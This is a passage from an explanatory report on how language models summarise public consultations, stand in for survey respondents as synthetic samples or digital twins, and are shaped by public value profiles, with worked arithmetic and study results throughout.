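Aghaebe and colleagues compared this with a method called Fusion-of-N, in which the language model combines the reviews itself. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they covered the critics' opinions and how clearly they showed disagreement.

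| Model that wrote the summary | Coverage, model combines | Coverage, formula combines | Disagreement, model combines | Disagreement, formula combines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The formula helped the weak models a lot but did little for the stronger ones, and GPT-5's summaries showed disagreement less clearly with it than without it. So for a government that can afford a strong model, the formula's main advantage is that officials can inspect it.

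They would need to inspect it carefully. Suppose 60 of 100 critics praise the acting and 40 pan it. If f simply adds up the distances, the description "good acting" conflicts with 40 critics and "bad acting" with 60, so the formula picks "good acting". The view of the other 40 is lost before the language model starts writing. With a simple sum and yes-or-no opinions like these, merging gives the majority's answer on every aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting. As in the earlier example of a city's accessibility budget, a rule that gives more weight to large distances would protect the 40 better.

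Film reviews are also easier to reduce to a fixed list of topics than opinions on public policy. If the list for the bus consultation covered only fares, routes and punctuality, no formula could recover the comments about ramps.

### Consult and the human reviewers

The British government's tool Consult has had more public testing than most. It suggests themes for each question, officials check and refine them, and the tool then assigns every response to one or more themes. The usual measure of its accuracy is the F1 score, which compares two sets of labels:

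F1 = 2 × labels in common ÷ (labels in one set + labels in the other)

Consult scored 0.76 in an early test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, according to the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) by Incubator for AI, the government team that developed Consult. Consult would get this score if it and a reviewer each applied 100 labels and agreed on 76 of them.

The UK government reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 on the review of the water industry, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against one another. That review informed the decision to abolish the industry's regulator, Ofwat (Horton, 2025, *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days*). In a larger test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on reforming disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found that Consult's labels matched the reviewers' labels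 more closely than the reviewers' labels matched each other.

This is good evidence that Consult can replace much of the routine sorting, but weak evidence about rare views, because a single score over all labels depends almost entirely on the common themes. Suppose reviewers apply 10,000 labels for common themes, and Consult also applies 10,000, of which 8,000 match the reviewers' labels. The score is 0.80. If the reviewers also find a rare theme in 100 responses and Consult misses every one, the score falls only to 0.796.

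The Scottish evaluation also reports that Consult's errors barely changed the ranking of themes, which it describes as the key driver of policy recommendations. A theme that 1% of people raise will rank near the bottom however accurately the tool counts it. If officials work mainly from the ranking, better labelling won't bring that theme to their attention.

### Does human checking catch what the tool misses?

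In the Scottish test, reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of responses. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports that they spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. That may be plenty for a one-line answer, but a hurried reviewer who sees the tool's label first could also accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves, which may explain some of the agreement.

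The Department for Transport blind-tested a similar tool by comparing its output with themes that people had found on their own. The department explains that it also ran live pilots, in which reviewers could see and amend the tool's themes. Highways Magazine reports that the tool found about 75% of the human-made themes in the blind tests and 90% of the final themes in the pilots. The consultations may have differed in difficulty, but seeing the tool's list probably also influenced the reviewers' final themes, so the blind figure is the safer guide.

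The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* describes a tool that deliberately looks for rare views. In its first step, several language models extract the main themes as well as rare ones, called "golden insights". The department estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of handling a medium-sized consultation, which could free staff to read the unusual responses themselves.

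The labelling step may work against rare views. According to Computer Weekly, several models label each response, and a theme counts only if a majority of them agree. Suppose three models make mistakes independently. If each detects a theme 80% of the time, the majority detects it about 90% of the time. But if the theme is worded unusually and each model detects it only 40% of the time, the majority detects it about 35% of the time.

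DSIT had a waiting list for Consult in July 2026 and planned to offer it across government in 2027. Neither tool's headline scores show how often it misses the concerns of a particular group, such as disabled people or those who write in poor English.

### Votes and regulations

Summaries are easier to check when people have voted as well as written. Polis calculates group-informed consensus from participants' votes, so a model writing a Polis report doesn't have to estimate how many people agree with a statement. Zhu and colleagues recount 2023 experiments by Small and colleagues, which suggested that models could help moderators write these reports, although they were limited in how much text they could process at once.

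In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to vote on statements about the area's future, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarised the results with its Sensemaker tool. Readers can check such a summary's claims of wide agreement against the votes, but to find out whether the model left out an important idea, they would have to read the statements themselves.

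Courts require US federal agencies to respond to significant comments on proposed rules, so one well-argued letter can matter more than a thousand copies of another. Spangher and colleagues write that at least seven agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. They also tested whether models can write comments like the public's.

Their own software for matching comments to regulations and to agencies' replies shows how uneven such tools can be. When people checked 50 labels from each of 11 steps, they found 95% of them correct. But one of those steps, a program that selects pairs of texts for closer examination, had an F1 score of 0.69 overall. It scored between 0.73 and 0.81 at four agencies and below 0.1 at six others, which each had only 1 to 25 correct matches to test it on. Scores based on so few examples are unreliable, but an agency in that position would have no good evidence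 that the program worked on its comments.

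## Can language models stand in for people who were not asked?

Even a good summary covers only the people who answered. To fill the gaps, some researchers and companies use synthetic respondents, language models that answer in a person's place. On political questions that pollsters ask often, their overall results can come within a few percentage points of a real survey's. Errors for particular groups are much larger. A December 2026 test found that models were less accurate for poor people, less educated people and ethnic minorities.

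### From a description to a digital twin

To build a synthetic respondent, a researcher writes a short description of a person, such as a 45-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas who finished high school and usually votes Democratic. The researcher prompts a language model with this description, a survey question and its answer options, and records the reply. The descriptions often come from people in a real survey, so that the mix of ages, ethnic groups and parties is right. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, from the American polling company Verasight, started with 2,000 interviews and used traits such as each person's race, age, education and party. The researcher can then weight and add up the replies like those of any other sample.

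A language model generates its reply using word probabilities it learned from text. Most of that text predates the survey, and much of it is about people like the woman in Texas but written by others.

A digital twin imitates one real person and starts from far more information. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, taken from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 Americans. It then compared the model's answers to new questions with the participant's own. It also tested the model with less information, such as a summary of the earlier answers, demographic traits alone, or no description at all.

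A twin can answer a question that the original person was never asked, but it can't replace someone who was never interviewed, because there would be nothing to build it from. For people outside every survey, such as those in the Myanmar states that the World Values Survey skipped, a researcher would have only a demographic description and whatever the model learned in training.

### The case for synthetic respondents

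The idea became popular after Argyle and colleagues published *Out of One, Many* in 2023. They described real participants in the American National Election Studies to GPT-3, an early language model, and found that its answers showed many of the same patterns as the participants' answers. They called the result a "silicon sample". Researchers writing for Harvard's Ash Center found that GPT-3.5's answers to questions on topics such as abortion and approval of the Supreme Court resembled those of real survey panels, both on average and when broken down by age and gender.

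A more recent study, led by researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University, compared one synthetic platform with seven online sampling services and 7,755 British participants. The platform's results closely matched those of the human panels, according to *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026). This is a fair test for a company that would otherwise buy an opt-in sample, since at least two of the panels were opt-in. It is a weaker test of accuracy, because a synthetic sample could match an opt-in panel and share its errors.

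Synthetic respondents also cost little and don't get tired, so researchers can give them very long questionnaires or use them to try out questions before a real survey. They are clearly attractive when an ordinary survey includes only ten people from a group, because a researcher could create 10,000 synthetic members in an afternoon.

The extra 9,990 add very little. Asking a model the same thing thousands of times gives a precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, but if that answer is 15 points from the truth, repetition won't correct it. This is a purer form of the problem with MY World's millions of ballots. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the best synthetic poll it could, in which adding more agents barely helped.

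Digital twins are more likely to contain real information about people. Park and colleagues (2024) built them from long interviews with about 1,000 Americans and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The twins reached a relative accuracy of 85%. This is how often a twin matches a person's answers, divided by how often the person gives the same answers two weeks later. For example, if a person repeats 80% of their answers, a twin that matches 68% of that person's answers scores 85%.

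*Funhouse Mirrors* reports much less encouraging results. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between people's answers and those of their twins was about 0.20, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no description of the person. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

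A high rate of matching answers can go with a low correlation, which helps reconcile the two results. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" is right 80% of the time but does not show who disagrees. The studies also asked about different things, and an interview about someone's life may cover more of what the General Social Survey asks. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, a September 2026 report on research into twins, Gupta (2026) says that the twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they imitate.

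The polling company Gallup is trying an approach like Park's. In fall 2025, it began in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. It has built agents from these interviews and is comparing the agents' answers with those of its real panel. Gallup says it will consider wider uses only if the evidence supports them. Even if the agents work well for the whole population, 1,000 agents represent no more members of a small group than an ordinary survey of the same size.

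### Pew's test of digital twins

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published its own test of whether AI-generated answers could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that Pew's AI twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to wrongly portray some answers as nearly universal.

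A model can make groups look both too uniform and too different from each other if it gives every person the most common answer in their group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second support a policy. The model would report 100% support in the first group and 0% in the second, widening the gap from 20 points to 100. If it instead ignored the groups and gave everyone an even chance of supporting the policy, the gap would disappear.

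| | First group | Second group | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Model gives each person their group's most common answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Model ignores the groups | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The total is exactly right in every row, so a company that compared only its national figure with a real poll would conclude that either model worked perfectly.

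Republicans held the presidency at the time of Pew's report, so a model can misrepresent powerful people as well as marginalised ones. But readers can check synthetic figures for Republicans against real polls, because American pollsters interview them in large numbers. It is harder to check figures for Black adults over 65 in one state, or for any other group that seldom appears in published results.

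Pew Research Center, which interviews only real people, had criticized the method before this test. In May 2026 it objected that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well and understate disagreement. It therefore had a position to defend, but no commercial interest in the result. Pew published its prompts and the list of variables in the twins' profiles, so other researchers can check whether a different set-up does better.

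### Worse than ignoring the groups

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) judges whether models' estimates for particular groups are useful by checking whether they are more accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The study compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models' estimates were less accurate than the survey average.

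Suppose 45% of poorer people and 55% of richer people support something, and the average is 50%. Using the average as the estimate for both groups would be wrong by 5 points for each. A model that estimated 35% and 65% would correctly identify which group was more supportive, but it would be wrong by 10 points for each, twice the error from ignoring the difference between the groups.

This standard is a little unfair to the models, because the average comes from the real survey and the models were not given it. Some of their error may therefore be about the whole population rather than about differences between groups. But people who want to know about a group often have a good national figure available. On this evidence, they would usually get a better estimate by applying that figure to the group than by asking a model, though the figure can also be misleading.

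Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Surveys often reach these groups least, and researchers would be most tempted to use synthetic substitutes for them.

Ratto found that models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and rarely got right which groups differed most. On some questions about access to services and other lived experience, they erased differences that the real surveys showed. That could badly mislead a development agency. If people in one group can't get to a clinic, a synthetic survey might show them as no worse off than anyone else, and a ranking of priorities based on it would not place clinics higher for them.

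Different models also sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. This makes it hard to correct the errors with a general rule, such as halving every gap between groups.

Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article whose figures deserve some caution, describes two studies in which synthetic responses understated or exaggerated differences between groups. In the first, the Nielsen Norman Group put a question about terminology to 604 professionals and 120 synthetic respondents. About 44% of the real product managers used terms from user-experience design, compared with 93% of the synthetic ones, so the synthetic managers looked much more like everyone else. In the second, Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested four models on questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The models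 made gaps between groups two to four times too large on questions linked to identity. One model picked the wrong group as the most supportive in half the General Social Survey comparisons and 72% of the World Values Survey ones.

### Errors that cancel in the total

The error in a national figure is an average of the errors for the groups, with each group counted by size:

overall error = Σ (group's share of the population × group's error)

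A model's errors for different groups can cancel in its estimate for the whole population. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and a model overstates its support for a policy by 27 percentage points while understating everyone else's by 3. The error in the model's estimate for the whole population is 0.1 × 27 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.

Verasight's tests show this pattern. In one, the overall error was about 4 points, but errors for groups averaged 10 points and reached 30. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, the first report in the series, Morris found overall errors of 4 to 23 points, depending on the model, and an average error of 8 points for major demographic groups. FlowingData, a statistics site, quotes an error of up to 15 points in that test for Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump.

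Surveys include few members of small groups, so a 30-point gap between their answers and the model's partly reflects chance in who was sampled. Chance is a weaker explanation for Black respondents, because a sample of 2,000 Americans that matched the population would include over 200 of them. That gives a margin of error of about 7 points, before any loss of precision from weighting.

### Flattening, and views from outside the group

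A model can get a group's average right and still miss the differences among its members. Suppose half of a group rates the police 2 out of 10 and the other half rates them 8. A model that predicts a 5 for every member gets the average right but assigns everyone a middling rating that nobody in the group gave.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, by Bisbee and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's answers with those of American National Election Studies respondents, who had rated how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. ChatGPT's ratings were close to the real ones on average but varied less, and they often failed to reproduce the links between people's traits and their feelings.

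In 2025 Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson gave two reasons why language models misrepresent demographic groups. First, online text rarely states who wrote it, so when a prompt asks for the views of a blind person, the model draws on text that mentions blindness, much of it written by sighted people. Second, training rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which favours a group's typical answer over its range of answers.

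The study tested this on four models with 3,200 human participants and 16 demographic identities. Some participants wrote about their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several groups, the models' answers were more like the outsiders' imitations than the members' accounts, and they were less varied than the members' answers. The models are old, so newer ones may do better. But the first reason would still apply, because even a more capable model can't learn from what members of a group never wrote down.

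This kind of error can be hard to notice from outside the group. If officials and the public both believe that members of a religious minority care mostly about religious law, a model that reproduces this belief will look accurate to both. Members who care mostly about rent would recognise the mistake, but the synthetic survey was used instead of asking them.

### Missing answers

Synthetic respondents also tend to choose less common answers too rarely. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* highlights options chosen by more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents. The original ChatGPT report found that even the best model almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did.

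These losses affect minority views, whoever holds them. They matter more when someone uses the synthetic survey to find out which concerns exist, because a reader might reasonably conclude that nobody had the concerns it missed.

Public consultations are harder for models to simulate than surveys because people have to think of their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Spangher and colleagues used a test called DOCKETBench to compare models' feedback on proposed American regulations with the comments that people and organisations had sent in. Between 18% and 30% of the models' feedback matched human comments, and agreement was lowest with labour unions.

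At least 70% of what the models contributed therefore matched no public comment, though some of it may still have been sensible. An agency could use a model to look for problems with a draft rule, but it couldn't rely on the result to show what the public thinks. This is especially true for workers, since the models were worst at predicting their unions' comments.

### Rare combinations of traits

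The views of people who belong to two groups that usually disagree are hard to predict from descriptions. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared answers from 18 models with responses to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey of Americans that includes their views on policy. The models did better than random guessing, and larger ones were generally more accurate, but accuracy fell substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans.

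The models relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. Suppose a model has learned that 80% of Republicans oppose a policy and 75% of Black Americans support it. Its prediction for a Black Republican depends on how it weights those two patterns, and it has few examples of Black Republicans to learn from. If it relies mainly on party, it assigns them the views of a mostly white group.

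Multilevel regression, the method behind the Xbox forecast, also draws on answers from similar people, but it uses any answers from the group's own members too. A language model given only a demographic description has no such answers. Shor and colleagues note that the press and earlier studies had recommended synthetic respondents especially for hard-to-reach groups, but their own results are evidence against that recommendation.

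They also gave models the same facts about each person, in the same words but a different order. The order should not matter, yet changing it could shift estimates for the whole public by ten points or more. For comparison, the five analyses of the Florida poll differed by at most five points.

The labels on answer options can also skew a model's answers. Shor and colleagues cite earlier work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models tended to choose whichever option was labeled "A". Shuffling the options removed that preference but made the answers almost random. Bisbee and colleagues found that minor changes to a prompt altered ChatGPT's answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. A company can update a model without notice, so a researcher who repeats a synthetic survey may be questioning a different model.

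Anyone who makes a synthetic survey has to choose a model, a description, an order and a way of asking. Cummins examined 252 combinations of these choices in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025). The combinations varied widely in quality. None was best in every respect, and those that did well in one often did badly in another. For example, a combination might rank people roughly correctly but get the spread of their answers wrong.

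This makes it easy for a dishonest researcher to get a preferred result. A pollster who dislikes the answer from 1,000 people must pay for another survey, but someone with a synthetic sample can change the prompt and rerun it within minutes. An honest researcher could also bias the result without meaning to, by adjusting the prompt until the figures look plausible. Registering the prompt and model in advance would help here too.

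### Old questions and new ones

Most tests compare synthetic answers with an existing survey, which can overstate the models' accuracy. Shor and colleagues point out that a model may have been trained on the survey's published results. If it is reproducing those results, its accuracy is little evidence of how well it would do on a question nobody has asked.

A language model can misjudge public opinion when opinion changes after its training text ends. In the Ash Center's experiment, GPT-3.5 did badly on questions about American involvement in the war in Ukraine. Its training text ended in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion, and its answers fitted the politics of that time, with liberals mostly against involvement and conservatives in favour. By the time the researchers asked real people, the pattern had reversed.

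A newer model would know about the invasion but would have the same problem with the next unexpected event. Verasight's most ambitious synthetic poll came within 2.1 points on approval of Trump, one of the most common questions in American polling, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that neither using a newer model (GPT-5) nor adding more personal data reliably improved accuracy.

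Elections offer a cleaner test, because nobody knows the result in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. Synthetic data was typically off by 8.3 points on the gap between the two main candidates, compared with 6.4 points for averages of real polls published the same day. That difference is small, and 14 races are too few to rule out luck. Voting is also unusually easy to predict from a person's party.

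The age of the training text may matter less for a profile of values, since people change their views on religion or family more slowly than their views on a war. But pollsters ask about most values far less often than about presidents, so a model has fewer results to learn from. The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from rich English-speaking countries, so it gives little idea of how well a model would describe the priorities of herders in Chad. There is less text about them, and hardly any polling to check the model's answers against.

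### Who benefits from the result

Much of this evidence comes from organisations with a commercial interest in the findings. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it gains if buyers distrust synthetic ones. It does give specific figures in its reports, and it concedes that synthetic samples can reproduce the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions. Ratto and Shor and colleagues, whose studies don't depend on Verasight's data, also found poor results for groups.

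StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* claims that the company's digital twins have an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 5 to 6 for opt-in panels. The figure for opt-in panels is plausible, as Pew measured 5.8. But the article is marketing, and the company chose the comparison. The 3.3-point figure is also an average for the whole population, so it could be accurate even if errors for small groups were several times as large.

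A buyer who cares about particular groups should ask for the model's error for each group, measured by someone independent of the sellers, on questions the model could not have seen.

### Correcting a model with real interviews

Researchers don't have to choose between people and models. Shor and colleagues suggest that combining the two may work better than replacing one with the other. One way is to interview a small random sample, have the model predict the same people's answers, and use the difference to correct the model's estimate for everyone:

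corrected estimate = model's average for the population + average of (person's answer − model's prediction) among those interviewed

Suppose a model estimates that 62% of the population supports a policy. Pollsters interview 500 people at random and find that 51% support it, but the model predicted 60% for those same people. The model's estimate for them was 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the population is 62 − 9 = 53%.

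With a proper random sample, this removes the model's bias on average, even if the model is poor. How much precision it adds depends on how well the predictions track differences between people. If researchers give the model's predictions the best possible weight, and can run the model on a very large population, the result is:

effective sample size ≈ number of interviews ÷ (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions. If r is 0.7, adding the predictions makes 500 interviews about as informative as 980. If r is 0.2, the average for the twins in *Funhouse Mirrors*, it makes them about as informative as 521, a saving of 21 interviews.

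A bad model can make the estimate less precise if researchers apply the first formula without reducing the weight given to the model's predictions. When r is 0.2 and the predictions vary as much as the answers do, the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from about 312 ordinary interviews, so the pollsters would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model.

The same arithmetic applies within a group. With 20 respondents, the margin of error is about 22 points. A correlation of 0.2 between the model's predictions and people's answers barely changes that, while a correlation of 0.7 reduces it to about 16. That would be a real gain for a group that is expensive to reach, but the estimate would still be too rough to show whether most members support something, unless opinion was lopsided. The correlation also has to hold inside the group. A model that predicts differences between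 Democrats and Republicans well may be no use for predicting differences among members of one small church.

Researchers can't calculate a correction for a group with no respondents, because they have no real answers to compare with the model's estimates. They could use the correction calculated from the people they did interview, but this assumes that the model makes the same error for both groups. Suppose the model overstates support by 9 points among the people interviewed, but estimates 25% in a group that nobody reached, where true support is 30%. Subtracting 9 points gives 16%, which increases the error from 5 points to 14.

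This is a realistic danger, because Pew's results and Ratto's both show that models make different errors for different groups. The data wouldn't reveal the error, since the corrected figure would look as precise as the others. Someone would have to interview members of the group to find out how wrong the figure was. Fifty randomly chosen members would give a margin of error of about 14 points, and their answers would be better evidence of the group's views than any number of synthetic ones.

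## What happens when a value profile is used to shape an AI system?

Developers can use a value profile to change how a language model answers questions about values. In tests, the answers usually move toward the profile but don't fully match it, and the improvement is much larger for some groups than for others. Researchers disagree about whether a model should match a population's values.

### Whose opinions do models express by default?

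To find a model's default opinions, researchers ask it survey questions without describing a person for it to imitate, then compare its answers with the public's. For questions with ordered options, many use the Wasserstein distance. This is how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the public's:

alignment = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

Suppose 50% of the public agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 30% disagree, but a model always agrees. To match the public, 20% of the model's answers must move one step, to neutral, and 30% must move two, to disagree, so the distance is 0.8 and the alignment is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.6. The model gets this middling score even though it never gives the answers that half the public chose.

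*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) traces this score to OpinionQA, a 2023 test in which Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. According to *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), OpinionQA and similar studies found that models trained on human feedback tended to share the views of the people who gave it, who were mostly young, liberal, well educated and not religious. Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries in GlobalOpinionQA, using questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. In 2023, Atari and colleagues reported that models mostly reflect Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

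Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern within Europe. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 47 questions from the European Social Survey. They asked each question 20 times, took the model's most common answer, and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They scored each person on each question by dividing the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracting the result from 1. Someone who picks 2 on a five-point scale when the model picks 4 scores 0.6.

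Average scores were highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.09. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims, who had the lowest scores of any social group. People who lived comfortably on their income scored about 0.04 higher than those who had the most difficulty living on theirs, and people with more education also scored higher. These gaps are consistent but not huge, since 0.05 is a quarter of a step on a five-point question.

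A high score doesn't always mean a model shares people's values. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745, but it also tended to pick the middle option. On a five-point question, the middle option scores at least 0.6 whatever answer a person gave. Wightman and colleagues found that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not explain the main differences between groups, though it may account for some of them.

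Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, at least as much as 15 other social traits, such as income, education and religion, combined. Country and those traits together explained 28% to 43%. Giving every country the same mix of people barely changed the gaps between countries. But on 21 questions about basic personal values, such as how much someone identifies with a person who values tradition, country explained much less than the other traits for most models. A country's profile is therefore a reasonable guide to people's opinions on public issues, but a poorer guide to their personal values.

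Telling a model where its user lives does little to bring its answers closer to that country's survey results. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's default answers were 0.343 away from the matching country's survey results. The distance was 0.336 when the prompt gave the user's country and 0.270 when it asked how a person from that country would answer. GPT-5.4 could evidently predict a country's answers more accurately than it matched them by default. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with either of the two country prompts.

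### Principles chosen by the public

Developers can change the defaults by asking the public for rules. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge and revise answers, which become its training data. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and its partners asked roughly 1,000 Americans what the principles should be.

In the process *C3AI* (2025) describes, participants submitted statements about how an AI should behave and voted on them. The researchers selected statements based on the votes, grouped similar ones, rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. Four people did the selecting and rewriting. Suppose participants had written that an AI should never assume a disabled person needs help, and the researchers had merged this into a principle about respecting everyone. The principle would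 still be popular, but the model would not be trained on the specific instruction. This matters because earlier work cited in *C3AI* found that broad principles make a model fairly harmless but specific ones give finer control.

The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it did about as well on language and math tests. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the matter positively than to refuse. These improvements can't be traced to particular principles. According to *C3AI*, nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any one principle in its constitution.

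*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. Polis, the voting tool, can soften this by favouring statements that every group of voters supports. But a principle that only a minority wants will fail under either rule, even if the majority would lose nothing by accepting it.

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, call the project consultative because participants gave their views but had no say over the final model. They report that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models, even though it acknowledged that the public's constitution overlapped little with its own.

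### OpenAI's comparison with its own rules

For its 2025 exercise, OpenAI started from its existing rules, the Model Spec. Roughly 1,000 participants each ranked replies to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. They could also write their own criteria for a good reply, and could write in their native language. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three replies to cover a range of realistic opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o.

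The reported 80% agreement is between the participants' rankings and those of a language model, which ranked the same replies according to the Spec. The participants never read the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that a different model might rank the replies differently. The model had also been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings could match people's for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

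Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording, and kept whatever brought the Spec's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

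Some proposals only clarified what the Spec already meant, while others changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some, but was less willing to change rules that rank higher in the Spec, especially those that nobody using its models can override. It worried about mass persuasion, and that a permissive rule might depend on a model correctly guessing a user's intent. People who ranked erotic replies had not been asked to weigh children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. These are good reasons not to treat a ranking of single replies as a vote on policy, but acting on them left OpenAI to decide which public preferences counted.

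OpenAI looked only for preferences that the crowd shared, and left disagreements among participants to future research. It also did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. A minority could therefore take part, disagree with both the Spec and the majority, and have no effect on the proposals.

### Turning survey answers into training data

Public exercises like these are small, so some researchers reuse surveys that already cover many countries. Surveys record which option a person chose, but preference training needs a question with a better and a worse answer. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to convert survey responses into this format.

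The source data come from 156,658 people in 92 countries who took part in the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study of 2017–2022. The questions were sorted into 59 groups, and only the 41 that ask what people ought to do or value were kept. The rest covered matters such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. The first release includes 100 people from each of 20 countries, selected to match their country's mix of sex, age and education.

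A language model then received each person's traits and answers to a group of questions, and wrote several scenarios, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. For example, if a woman had rated family as very important and work as less important, the model might invent a user who must choose between a promotion abroad and caring for a parent. The preferred reply would favour staying, and the rejected one would favour the job. A second prompt expanded both replies into the style of an AI assistant. This produced about 500,000 preference triplets, each made up of a scenario and its two replies, or roughly 250 per person.

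The survey had no question about a promotion or a sick parent. The model generated the dilemma and the reasons for staying, and the example assumes that the woman would apply her general answer to this case. Agarwal and colleagues checked examples by hand and found them well grounded in the survey, though some had details that didn't fit the culture. All the text is in English. A group that makes up 1% of a country would have about one member among the 100 people, and generating half a million triplets from their answers doesn't add anyone else's views.

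Converting survey answers into triplets keeps much of the information about which country a person comes from. A simple program choosing among five countries identified the right one 89% of the time from people's survey answers and 78% of the time from their triplets. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the triplets for each of the five countries. They scored each copy's replies to 900 dilemmas and compared the scores with those from GLOBE, an older study of national cultures. Training reduced the error by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). Real survey answers worked better than invented personas in a separate test for India, where training on PLURAL reduced the error by 18% and training on the personas reduced it by 7%.

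However, GLOBE's figures come from 17,300 middle managers, so the test measures whether a model moved closer to the values of people with office careers. In another test, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. They preferred the PLURAL-trained model's reply to the original model's about two-thirds of the time, though the result for Brazil was not statistically significant. Another 72 people, in India and Brazil, compared the PLURAL-trained model with one trained on the preferences of 3,500 people in five countries, and only those in India clearly favoured the PLURAL-trained model. The judges were mostly young and male, and the recruitment website had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe for the test. Judges asked to pick the more typical reply may also favour stereotypes.

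The five trained models were much more alike than the five countries are, keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries in the GLOBE scores. Training the models to copy the preferred replies, without using the rejected ones, raised this to 30%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a change that all five models share, such as becoming less American, and little of it from changes specific to India or Japan.

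### When a method removes disagreement

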